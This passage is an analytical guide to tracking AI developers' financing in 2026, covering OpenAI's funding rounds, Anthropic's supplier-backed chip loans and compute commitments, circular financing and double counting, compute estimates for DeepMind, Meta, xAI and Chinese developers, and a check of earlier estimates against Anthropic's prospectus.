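| After the target fell | Early discussions | $15 billion to $20 billion | Not settled | None | Uncertain |
| 6 November | Closed for $11 billion, late discussions for the rest | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more possible | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | Likely |
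| 12 November | Closed | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | At least $11 billion | Likely |

The last two rows are rated below "confident" because they rely on unnamed sources. The $15 billion total also doesn't show that OpenAI had received the final $4 billion. The figure could still grow, since Nairametrics reports that OpenAI was working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors.

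With this round, OpenAI's equity commitments for 2026 come to $137 billion. Payments with a date and a source account for $81 billion of that. The other $56 billion consists of Nvidia's $30 billion, the smaller investors' $12 billion, SoftBank's October tranche and the last $4 billion of the November round. OpenAI has probably received much of this too, so $81 billion is best treated as a minimum.

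### Common errors

Counting talks as deals can produce large errors. Nvidia's $100 billion plan of September 2025 was only a letter of intent, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said it was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). A database that had recorded the plan as funding would have overstated what Nvidia eventually promised by $70 billion. Reports from late in a negotiation are better but still unreliable. On 3 February 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) described the deal as close to complete, but within a month Nvidia had promised $30 billion. Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) gave the right amount for Amazon in January, but put the whole round at up to $100 billion.

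A round that grows after it is announced is also easy to count twice. OpenAI announced $110 billion in February and $122 billion in March, which includes the $110 billion. Nairametrics mentions both figures in one article, several paragraphs apart, so a careless reader could record $232 billion. In November, adding the $30 billion target, the $11 billion first payment and the $15 billion total would have produced $56 billion from a $15 billion round. The best protection is to give each round one permanent name in the database and attach every new report to it. An investor's running total needs the same care. SoftBank had already invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI before this round, so a report that it has invested $64.6 billion would include only $30 billion of new promises.

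Wording and currency cause smaller problems. The Straits Times wrote that Nvidia and SoftBank "each put in" $30 billion on a day when SoftBank was only making, or about to make, its first payment of $10 billion. The same newspaper's headline figure of $157 billion is in Singapore dollars and equals the widely reported US$122 billion.

For forecasting, the worst error is to count long-term promises as if investors had paid them all in one quarter. CB Insights' entry for the $122 billion round makes OpenAI's funding appear to collapse in the second quarter of 2026, but payments from Amazon and SoftBank rose from $15 billion in the first quarter to $23.7 billion in the second and $31.3 billion in the third. Nvidia's undated payments could change the exact pattern, but OpenAI was clearly still receiving large amounts of new money long after the round closed.

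## Adding debt, leases and supplier-backed finance

Funding round totals exclude much of the money used for a developer's computing capacity, because other companies borrow that money. A company created for the purpose takes out a loan, buys chips or builds a data center, and rents them to the developer. The developer's rent repays the loan over several years. The developer gets to use the chips but never receives the cash, so the loan isn't part of its external finance.

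Anthropic is the best-documented case. In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with those plans, all borrowed by other companies. That debt is equivalent to more than half of the $95 billion in equity Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026.

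### $34.5 billion for chips

Most of the debt pays for tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. The deal works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion against the promised rent. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, who also include the investment firm Blackstone and global banks.
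3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers part of any remaining loss.

This is supplier-backed finance because Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, guarantees the loan and so makes it cheaper. Broadcom lends nothing itself, so the guarantee adds nothing to the total unless Broadcom has to pay.

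The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Like OpenAI's $122 billion round, the loan therefore needs separate entries for the amount promised and the amount paid. It has three tranches:

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
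| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom's guarantee has a reported limit of $29 billion. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, describes it as covering interest payments, but interest on the A2 tranche comes to $1.38 billion a year, or less than $7 billion over five years. A $29 billion limit makes sense only if Broadcom also guarantees the loan itself, as Epoch AI describes.

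### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% measures

A2 lenders have both Broadcom's guarantee and an earlier claim on the money than B lenders, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B doesn't measure the value of the guarantee alone. Suppose Anthropic defaults while AI XPV Platform owes the full $34.5 billion. If the racks sell for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders recover their $30 billion, and the B lenders get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom pays nothing, and the A2 lenders are repaid in full only because they come before the B lenders. If the racks sell for only $20 billion, Broadcom supplies the other $10 billion for A1 and A2, and the B lenders get nothing.

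Because the rate gap reflects both protections, Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth to the lenders. On $24 billion, that limit is $660 million a year.

The gap doesn't measure the chance that Anthropic will default, either. Lenders also care how much they could recover by selling or re-leasing the chips, and TPUs suit fewer users than Nvidia's chips do, as Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA points out in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

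The rate gap also doesn't show how much Anthropic could have borrowed without help. Broadcom's guarantee raised the debt to investment grade, which let insurers and pension funds buy it, according to Capacity's *How Googles 150bn Anthropic chip deal reshapes AI finance*. Anthropic's own bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, as the blogger Zvi notes. Investors who accepted 8.5% on $4.5 billion might have wanted a higher rate on $34.5 billion, or refused to lend that much. The guarantee could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than the rate gap suggests.

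In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, a group of banks and Blackstone agreed to finance another company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, or 68% of the deal, compared with 84% for the $34.5 billion loan. Lenders may have become more willing to bear Anthropic's risk themselves, although two deals are weak evidence of a trend.

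### $15.2 billion for data centers

Anthropic also needs data centers for the chips. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, with loans ranging from $1.3 billion for the Abernathy site to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. Each company will lease its building to Fluidstack, a data-center operator, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

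At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf has committed to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack will rent them for at least ten years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return for this guarantee, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche, probably in part because Google's guarantee starts only when the lease does, so it doesn't cover construction delays. There is no comparable Lake Mariner loan without Google's support, so the guarantee's effect on the interest rate is unknown.

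Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders committed almost $50 billion to a young company's expansion, including $4.5 billion without a supplier's guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone also describe the chip loan as the first in a program for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

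However, the evidence is stronger for lenders' confidence in Broadcom and Google than in Anthropic, because one of those two companies provides some support for more than 90% of the money. Such support has limits. If financed in the same proportions as the first loan, 20 gigawatts of chips would need roughly $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of guarantees from Broadcom, although earlier guarantees would shrink as the developers paid their rent. Capacity notes that the telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel financed their own customers in the late 1990s and suffered painful losses when customers failed.

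### Why a purchase commitment is not a flow

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services in the future, in this case mostly computing capacity over several years. The total outstanding on a given date is a stock, and the payments are a flow. Signing a contract brings the developer no money and may not require it to pay anything in the year it signs.

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It also gave enough dates to turn the total into a rough schedule.

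| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Spreading the $900.9 billion evenly would give about $47 billion a year, which is far too low for the late 2020s. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before 2030, so the low average after that year doesn't mean it expects to need less compute.

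Actual payments also depend on delivery. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that cloud companies must build and deliver capacity before they earn the money. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered. It has less freedom with Google and Amazon, because it must pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum.

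The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the original terms, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either company could withdraw on 90 days' notice. The companies have since expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it did so at the end of March, it would owe at most about $28 billion for October 2026 through June 2027, less than a quarter of the $120.5 billion. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the capacity until 2029.

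### Reconciling the totals for Anthropic's contracts

In September and October 2026, news reports put Anthropic's computing contracts at between $417 billion and $807 billion. The figures differ mostly because the reports counted different suppliers.

Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over ten years, according to a Reuters article of 29 September that CNA republished as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The total is made up of $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment leases, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

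The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, reported about $450 billion of cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancelable. That figure includes up to $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, which Reuters left out. It probably excludes Broadcom, whose contracts are equipment leases rather than cloud services. Adding Broadcom to the Journal's figure gives about $611 billion, and adding Nscale and Lambda to Reuters' figure gives $604 billion. The two reports give similar totals once they cover the same suppliers, which supports an estimate of over $600 billion.

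The published tallies of about $800 billion add newer and less certain amounts.

| What the total includes | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters' six partners, 29 September | $518.2 billion | $518.2 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | $85.9 billion | $604.1 billion |
| Increases for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google by 26 October | $52.9 billion | $657 billion |
| Google chips expected from 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | $782 billion to $807 billion |

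Tom's Hardware calculated the same final range from the public prospectus. The upper end, $807 billion, also matches MarketWatch's figure and the New York Times tally in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that number as fixed liabilities, because it combines firm contracts with possible spending.

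*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates the $417 billion figure to 31 December 2025 and adds the $125 billion to $150 billion for later capacity to reach $542 billion to $567 billion. That date is probably wrong, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at the end of 2025, or $216 billion with all the Broadcom leases included. The $417 billion more likely covers contracts signed after that date. Its exact scope is unclear, so it shouldn't be combined with the other totals.

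Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November. This total covers contracts signed before and after 30 September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments without fixed dollar commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Those include payments for the later Google chips and probably those under the AMD deal.

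Excluding those two items and including a further increase in the Google contract, the named contracts come to about $644 billion. Roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total must therefore come from elsewhere, such as deals that the prospectus mentions but doesn't describe. Interest on the leases may account for some of it.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments. The prospectus's table of contractual obligations totals only $320 billion, probably because it omits leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September.

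The rise from $518 billion in September to $900.9 billion in November therefore reflects wider coverage as well as new contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) adds that Reuters' figure covered a decade, while the November figure runs through 2045.

### Circular financing and double counting

Circular financing sends an investor's money back to it, as in Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI, so the same dollar is easy to count several times. Suppose a cloud company invests one dollar in Larch:

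1. The cloud company buys $1 of new Larch shares, which a funding tracker counts as $1 of investment.
2. Larch spends the dollar on the cloud company's computing services, and the cloud company reports $1 of sales.
3. The cloud company spends the dollar on chips for its data center and reports $1 of capital expenditure.

Adding these figures would give $3 of "AI investment", but only $1 left the two companies, when the cloud company paid for the chips. In practice, cloud companies often buy the chips before they sell the computing, but the double counting is the same either way.

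Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are partly circular. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, can invest another $20 billion and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Even if Amazon provided the full $48 billion and Anthropic spent all of it on Amazon's cloud, that would cover only 44% of the minimum. The other $62 billion would have to come from customers or other investors.

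Broadcom's arrangement could be more directly circular. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to help pay for leased TPUs. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) reports that this would cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease and that Broadcom may bring in another lender. If Broadcom buys the notes itself, it will be lending Anthropic money to rent equipment built with Broadcom chips. UA.News reports that the notes normally pay 9% interest, but that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions.

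Circular financing can still pay for real chips that real customers use. To avoid counting the money more than once, an analyst can keep three separate columns and never add them together:

1. **Money received:** Count the cash a developer gets for new shares and loans, and mark any that comes from its suppliers.
2. **Capacity bought:** Count chips and buildings once, at the price paid to the outside supplier, whichever company buys them. Leave out the loans, rent and cloud sales that pay for them.
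3. **Contracts outstanding:** Record what the developer has promised to pay as of a stated date, and show the cancelable part separately. Subtract each payment when the developer makes it.

In the Larch example, the dollar counts once under money received and once under capacity bought. Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip loan adds nothing to money received. The chips count under capacity bought as they arrive, and Anthropic's unpaid rent counts under contracts outstanding.

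The third column probably already includes that rent. Anthropic owes $161.2 billion on Broadcom leases, including $125.2 billion on the lease linked to the convertible notes. The remaining $36 billion is close to the size of the chip loan and probably pays for the same equipment. If so, adding the loan to Anthropic's contracts would count those chips twice.

### Borrowing by the cloud companies

Cloud companies buy much of the capacity that developers use, and they too are running short of internal cash to pay for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for long-lived assets. A company that invests more than this must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Alphabet spent more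 than it generated that quarter, but one company's results don't confirm the forecast for all five.

In November, Reuters reported a warning from the Bank of England that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. Supplier guarantees could add to that risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that the guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, according to UA.News.

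The main reply to these warnings is that demand has so far kept pace with spending. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. In the third quarter, demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had under contract, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short.

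Strong demand today doesn't guarantee that Anthropic can make payments that run until 2045. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic can easily afford its contracts if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand is close to saturation. Anthropic's sales would have to grow by more than 70% from their third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year just to cover the average annual payments scheduled from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

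## Estimating spending inside large companies and in China

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs raise no funding rounds, so venture totals leave them out. Yet at the end of 2025, DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic, and Meta's unit probably used not much less than Anthropic. Google and Meta publish their total spending but not the share that goes to frontier models, so outsiders have to estimate it.

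### The allocation method

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Work out how many AI chips the parent company has running.
2. Estimate the share that its frontier developer uses.
3. Multiply the result by the yearly cost of a chip.

Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, so a newer chip can count as several.

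Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) covers the first two steps for Google. Google owned chips worth roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 4 million H100e were running, assuming chips take three months to install. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommending videos, but some of the cloud half also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind accounts for slightly under half of Google's AI compute in total.

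Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later estimated DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. That is about 40% of the 4 million, with a range of 25% to 64%.

The cost of a chip is harder to find, because Google doesn't publish what DeepMind's compute costs. Other companies' figures give a rough idea:

- **OpenAI's rent:** OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million. The average of those two figures gives about $15,000 per H100e. If capacity grew by a steady percentage, the average over the year was lower and the cost was nearly $18,000. Dividing by the year-end capacity would give only $9,000, which is too low because OpenAI had most of those chips for only part of the year.
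- **Anthropic's rent:** Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and began the quarter with about 1.19 million H100e. That implies at most $10,000 a year, perhaps because Anthropic uses many of Amazon's cheaper chips.
- **The cost of owning:** Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build and equip a gigawatt, spread over five years, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it, comes to about $9,000 per H100e if a gigawatt holds as much computing power as it did at OpenAI.

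DeepMind's cost is probably near the bottom of this range, since Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. The central value below is therefore $12,000, between the rents Anthropic and OpenAI seem to pay.

| | Chips DeepMind uses | Yearly cost per H100e | Yearly cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 million | $9,000 | $9 billion |
| Central | 1.6 million | $12,000 | $19 billion |
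| High | 2.5 million | $18,000 | $45 billion |

The result is a yearly rate as of the end of 2025, not DeepMind's spending during 2025, when it had fewer chips. It covers research and serving customers, but not staff. The high value is five times the low one, but DeepMind's true cost would reach either end only if the chip count and the price were both at their highest or both at their lowest.

An analyst can also start from the parent company's capital expenditure. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and 40% of that is about $21 billion, which exceeds the central estimate for a full year. Alphabet's growth since 2025 explains part of the difference. The rest arises because Alphabet pays upfront for equipment it will use for years, and some of the spending goes to things other than AI chips. The chip method is better for comparing DeepMind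 with a developer that rents computing power, while capital expenditure is better for estimating how much cash Alphabet needs.

For Meta Superintelligence Labs, applying the same costs to Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 million H100e gives central spending of $12 billion a year, with a range of $5 billion to $29 billion. The share of Meta's compute that goes to frontier AI is especially uncertain. Outside estimates put it at about half in mid-2025, but Zuckerberg then made frontier AI a much higher priority. Meta also began renting large amounts of cloud capacity late that year, so its own chips no longer account for all the compute it uses.

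### Most AI compute is not frontier compute

Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers at the end of 2025 rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Data-center power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips, less other uses |
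| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | An internal OpenAI memo and known data centers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips, less other uses |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Its data centers in Memphis |

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It compared their use with the total compute running worldwide, which it estimated from chip sales. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million would have been running if installation took three months after sale, or about 12 million if it took six.

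This delay is the main uncertainty, and it can change the conclusion. The central estimates in the table total 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The shorter delay looks more likely, because the cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But chipmakers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would lengthen the delay.

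The share of the world's AI compute that frontier developers don't use runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and software for fields such as biology and robotics. Total data-center spending therefore overstates frontier investment. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that American companies will invest roughly $800 billion in data centers in 2026. If 38% of that went to compute for frontier developers, it would come to about $300 billion.

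That $300 billion could be too low, because a share measured on chips already running may not hold for new ones. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the total and those growth rates continued, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Analysts therefore need to update the share every year.

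### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI moved in the opposite direction from most subjects of venture data: its funding rounds ended when it joined SpaceX, but its accounts became visible. SpaceX's prospectus reported an AI unit made up of xAI and the social network X. In 2025, the unit had revenue of $3.2 billion and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion, according to the venture investor Tunguz. It lost $6.4 billion that year, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

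These accounts provide a check on the allocation method. At $12,000 each per year, xAI's 615,000 H100e would cost $7.4 billion. The AI unit's operating costs in 2025 were about $9.6 billion, including staff and the cost of running X. The figures are compatible, but X's share of the costs is too uncertain for this to be a strict test.

Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* describes SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, as effectively subsidizing xAI. But Starlink could pay for only a small part of xAI's expansion, because it made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025 and spent $4.2 billion on its own equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI unit's capital expenditure reached $7.7 billion, and SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion. xAI still depended heavily on outside money, which now came through SpaceX's share sales and borrowing.

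The accounts became harder to interpret in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, roughly half of what xAI used at the end of 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to the developer Reflection AI and to Google, in a deal worth $30 billion according to Nairametrics. The AI unit's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026) to $7.6 billion in the third. The unit also became profitable, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, but its profit is weak evidence that xAI's own models make money.

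The AI unit's capital expenditure is now only an upper limit on investment in xAI. Analysts should assign each chip to the developer that uses it, to avoid counting capacity twice. Colossus 1 belongs in Anthropic's total while Anthropic rents it, and in xAI's total if SpaceX takes it back. xAI may still have more compute than before, because SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents and was training xAI's Grok 5 model there.

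Anthropic's rent also shows how much prices can vary. The original contract costs up to $15 billion a year, or $50,000 per H100e if all of it paid for Colossus 1. The true price per H100e is lower because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is still paying a large premium. Using a price for scarce capacity at short notice to estimate DeepMind's costs would greatly overstate them.

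SpaceX's finance chief expects capital expenditure to rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. Sriram reports instead that SpaceX expects spending to stay near the third-quarter level. The higher figure deserves more weight because it is specific and Hargreaves Lansdown also reports it.

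### Chinese developers

The counting rule for funding rounds works for China's standalone developers, but spending by Alibaba and ByteDance has to be estimated with the allocation method. Z.ai (also called Zhipu), MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and stock market listings, according to a summary of Rhodium's research in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

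In July, six months after listing in Hong Kong, MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion (about US$2 billion) from new shares and convertible debt, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). Trackers of unlisted companies would not count that money. Z.ai, which also listed there in January, planned to spend most of its proceeds on improving its models, mainly by buying chips, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*, which cites the New York Times.

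Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, supplied about 20 billion yuan of the more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) that the company raised in June. His share is a poor measure of demand from outside investors. On 6 October, Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) put the company's next round at 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) or more. It grew to a final total of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the round's confidence grade is "likely".

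If Rhodium's August total includes none of that round, the four companies had raised about $42 billion in 2026 by the end of October. OpenAI alone had secured $137 billion in commitments by mid-November.

State support is easy to miss in these totals. Moonshot's Chinese operating company has no government body among its direct shareholders, but WireScreen traced 18.1% of its ownership to eighteen government bodies through funds and partnerships. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state-backed investors offer access to computing power and data as well as money.

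However, most state support goes to areas other than frontier AI developers. State funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but 47% in chips and servers, and Rhodium expects the state to keep favoring chips over frontier developers. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Chinese state funds also put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 to 2023, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* argues that counting state funds brings China considerably closer to the United States. But the $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year, and adding that to China's 2025 total would still leave American investment about fourteen times as large.

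Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their models out of larger budgets. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the year to March 2026, largely in cloud computing and data centers, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Applying DeepMind's range of 25% to 64% would give $5 billion to $12 billion for Alibaba's frontier models, but Alibaba may divide its compute quite differently. Capital expenditure can also leave out important payments. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent, which also develops models, made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in addition to 59 billion yuan of capital expenditure.

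Tencent has also invested in Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but that money already counts in their totals.

American costs per chip are a poor guide to costs in China. Developers using Chinese chips need two to four times as much computing power to train their models, according to an analyst quoted in Malay Mail's *As China’s ‘AI Tigers’ go public, analysts warn of mounting costs* (2026). Low spending can also reflect a shortage of chips rather than money. Rhodium attributes a fall in Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 to difficulty obtaining chips.

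Chinese developers also have much less revenue to spend. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* cites an October 2026 Epoch AI report that puts annual revenue at about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The total is about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap may be somewhat smaller because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models. Rhodium's total of $10.7 billion for seven companies is similar but uses the same figures for ByteDance and Alibaba, so it is not independent confirmation.

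The four standalone Chinese developers raised about nine times their annual revenue in 2026, while OpenAI's commitments were about three and a half times its revenue. Rhodium concludes that the Chinese developers' expansion probably depends on the stock market staying favorable. It calculates that investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, so a fall in share prices could quickly make DeepSeek's next funding round smaller.

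## Checking outside estimates against Anthropic's accounts

Private developers don't publish accounts, so most estimates of their spending can't be checked. Anthropic became an exception on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. American rules require an outside auditor to check a prospectus's full-year accounts but not part-year ones, so the 2025 figures are more reliable than the 2026 figures.

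### Spending in 2025

Epoch AI built its estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures that the news site The Information reported that December. Anthropic was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion and the gross margin at 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so serving them would have cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Training and serving together came to $6.8 billion.

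*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the actual totals for expenses and compute, and *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) gives the revenue.

| 2025 | Estimate | Accounts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | 2% too low |
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
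| All other expenses | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | 45% too low |
| Total operating expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |

The compute estimate was good, and most of the $2.95 billion error in the total came from other expenses. About half of the error came from the $1.5 billion in Anthropic's 2025 costs for settling Bartz, a lawsuit over pirated books. Without the settlement, the estimate of total expenses would have been 13% too low.

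Much of the remaining error probably arises because The Information reported an EBITDA loss, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. When companies show such figures to investors, they often also exclude one-off costs and the shares they give their staff. Epoch AI meant to include staff shares in its totals, but it couldn't add back costs that the reported loss might have excluded. These adjustments can be large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.62 billion, a difference of $2.3 billion.

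The projections were also Anthropic's "optimistic" ones, but Epoch AI expected them to be close to the final figures because the year was nearly over. It still called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

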